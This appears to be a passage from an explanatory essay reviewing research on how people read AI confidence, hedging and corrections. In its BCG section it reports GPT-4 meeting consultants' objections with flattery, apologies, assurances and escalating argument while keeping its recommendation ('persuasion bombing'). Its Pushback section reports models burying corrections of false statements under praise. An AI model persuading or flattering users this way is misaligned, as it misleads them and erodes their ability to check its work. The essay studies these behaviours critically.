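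The choice of questions probably exaggerates the gap. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread roughly evenly over the range of token probabilities, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. The even spread also makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones by token probability.

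In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever their token probabilities. They also varied the length, from a bare sentence of about nine words to a full explanation of around a hundred. Readers gave more credence to surer wording and to longer explanations. But the extra length didn't help them find errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences.

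Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which it happened to match, such as "not sure" beside an answer with a low token probability. In these ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, and no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

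Matched wording improved participants' impressions but not the accuracy of the answers they chose on the exam questions, apparently because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites other experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy, so the benefit may depend on what else a person knows or can look up.

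### How people learn to trust a tone

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, based on models from 2023, that let people get used to a single assistant. The researchers collected phrases of certainty and doubt from nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models. When these models expressed certainty, 47% of their answers were wrong. That figure is out of date, but the tests on people are less dated because the researchers scripted the replies themselves.

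In one experiment, researchers showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often as on the confident ones, so a model can seem certain without saying that it is.

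Three new groups of 25 players then played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look the answer up scored nothing. In the first group, confident wording always came with a right answer and hedged wording with a wrong one, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the other two groups, the wording was misleading five times in the first 20 rounds and accurate after that.

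| Misleading wording in the first 20 rounds | Right choices in rounds 1–20 | Right choices in rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with confident wording | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedged wording | 66% | 98% |

A player who followed the wording would have chosen correctly in 75% of the first 20 rounds in either group. From round 21 the same strategy would have worked every time, but only the players who had seen needless hedging fully returned to it. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since a confident error lost the player a point, while a needless hedge only kept the player from earning one. Continued distrust was also fairly reasonable, because players had no way to know that the confident errors had stopped. The experiment gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect, because the groups were small and the results exclude the lowest-scoring fifth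 of players.

Zhou and colleagues also examined whether training on people's ratings might lead models to avoid hedging, which Leng and colleagues' tests of reward models had not settled. In the comparison data used to train one open reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging without especially liking certainty. The differences are small, though, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

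### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Unlike these readers, professionals at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) could dispute answers with the model, in a study Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The primary source is a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and four colleagues, who also presented the findings in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* in February 2026. In Walsh's account, 72 BCG employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

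When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported it. If the consultant pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mixture of claims to credibility, logical argument and rapport. The researchers named this pattern "persuasion bombing".

Accounts of the sample size differ. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants rather than 72. Both numbers could be right if 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its output. The prompt count fits this guess, since 4,339 prompts average about 18 per person for 244 people but 60 per person for 72.

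Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. The model's age limits how far the finding applies to current models. The possible lack of a correct answer matters more, because it leaves unclear whether the consultants' corrections were valid. The BCG Henderson Institute reports an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did 23% worse at business problem solving than those without it, so GPT-4 could mislead consultants on work of this kind. It is unclear whether the 72 consultants in the study Downes criticizes took part in that experiment.

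Transcripts can show that GPT-4 responded to challenges with more argument and the same conclusion. To show that it dismissed reviewers who were right, the researchers would have to separate challenges to bad recommendations from challenges to good ones. Many of the prompts also only asked for clarification or justification, which naturally leads to more argument. The categories are so broad that they count an apology for an error and a display of calculations as appeals to credibility, although an honest correction could contain both.

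Some of the escalation may reflect which consultants kept challenging GPT-4. Those who received a satisfactory correction had no reason to continue, so the longest disputes would be the ones in which the model had not given way, even if it usually did. The transcripts also don't show whether consultants who finally accepted the recommendation did so because of the rhetoric, because of the evidence, or because they ran out of time. An experiment could test this by giving the same challenge a neutral reply in some conversations and a persuasive one in others.

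The study is still useful because professionals raised their own objections during a task that resembled their work. Most experiments on repair and cave rates use a single scripted objection, which would miss tactics that appear only after several rounds.

### Corrections that readers miss

A model can also be right but fail to correct its user because it words the correction too gently. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, requests in five languages for study resources or academic papers. Each request contained a false statement. The models objected to the statement in 65% of their replies, but typically said outright that it was false in fewer than half of those objections. Other objections used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29% of all replies, the model combined an objection with praise or agreement.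 The replies averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection.

The researchers then tested such replies on 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. They used four kinds of reply: an explicit refutation, an indirect objection, an indirect objection preceded by praise or agreement, and praise or agreement alone. Each person read five replies of one kind and rated the accuracy of the false statements from 1 to 5, before and after reading the replies.

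For English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 47% of the time and German speakers 44%, compared with 29% for both groups after an indirect objection. Among Chinese speakers, only the mixture of affirmation and indirect objection had a significant effect. This unexpected result needs replicating, because the Chinese speakers were also more educated on average, and an even division would put only 25 people in each combination of language and reply.

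The researchers disguised the experiment's purpose by asking participants to pick out search terms from each reply, so it measured what people notice while doing another task. People who wanted to know whether a statement was true would probably read more carefully, and the models also refuted false statements more explicitly when asked to verify them.

Every statement in the experiment was false, so the experiment can't show whether a blunt but mistaken refutation would persuade people to give up a true belief. People relied on confident errors in Zhou and colleagues' game, which suggests that it could. The results therefore support plain corrections when a model has good grounds for them. If a user wrote that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930, "That's wrong, it opened in 1932" would probably work better than praising the question and mentioning much later that sources differ.

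*Pushback in a Haystack* also tried making each reply begin with "Wait a minute". The models objected more often and with less flattery, but some also objected more often to true statements. The researchers measured this effect only in the replies, so it is unclear how much the opening would help readers.

### Checking outside the conversation

When a reviewer asks a model whether it is sure, the reply has the same problem of tone as the first answer. Outside evidence, such as a newspaper report or a test the reviewer runs independently, gives the reviewer something else to judge by. It also supplies knowledge that participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues lacked when they overruled a model and did worse. Reviewers may need outside evidence even for work they helped to produce. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had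 BCG consultants do data science tasks outside their skills. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, but the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group was better at answering technical questions afterwards without its help.

Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat but reports no test of whether this improves decisions. In Zhou and colleagues' game, players could choose to look up an answer, but this only scored zero points, so the game did not test actual checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a model's help, measured how often people clicked links and searched the web. It compared displays that marked uncertainty for individual tokens, for the relations stated in an answer, or for the answer as a whole. People shown uncertainty for relations checked outside sources less, although such a display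 ought to encourage checking. They also reported relying more on the AI but did not agree with it more often. Marking individual tokens increased agreement without improving people's ability to detect errors.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough either. In the BCG Henderson Institute's experiment, even participants warned that GPT-4 could be wrong did not challenge its output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers did not check AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. If that is typical, managers could encourage checking by auditing some accepted answers and telling reviewers what they missed.

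Reviewers can also write down their own judgment before reading the model's defence. Without that record, a reviewer who changes their mind after reading a long argument may find it hard to tell whether a new fact or the argument's length persuaded them. An organisation that kept such records and later established the right answers could measure how often reviewers abandoned a right judgment and how often they corrected a wrong one. These would be the human equivalents of a model's cave and repair rates.

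In the experimental study *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which Zhou and colleagues cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos report that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before accepting advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. Asking people for their own judgment first is one such feature, but the study predates assistants that argue back over several rounds. All the participants in *Pushback in a Haystack* rated the statements before reading a reply, so that experiment can't show whether the first rating protected them.

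Writing down a judgment could also make a reviewer less willing to change it, much as Gemma changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible. To guard against this, the reviewer can record the evidence along with the judgment, such as "1932, from a newspaper report of the opening". If the model then produces a better source, the reviewer can compare the two sources.
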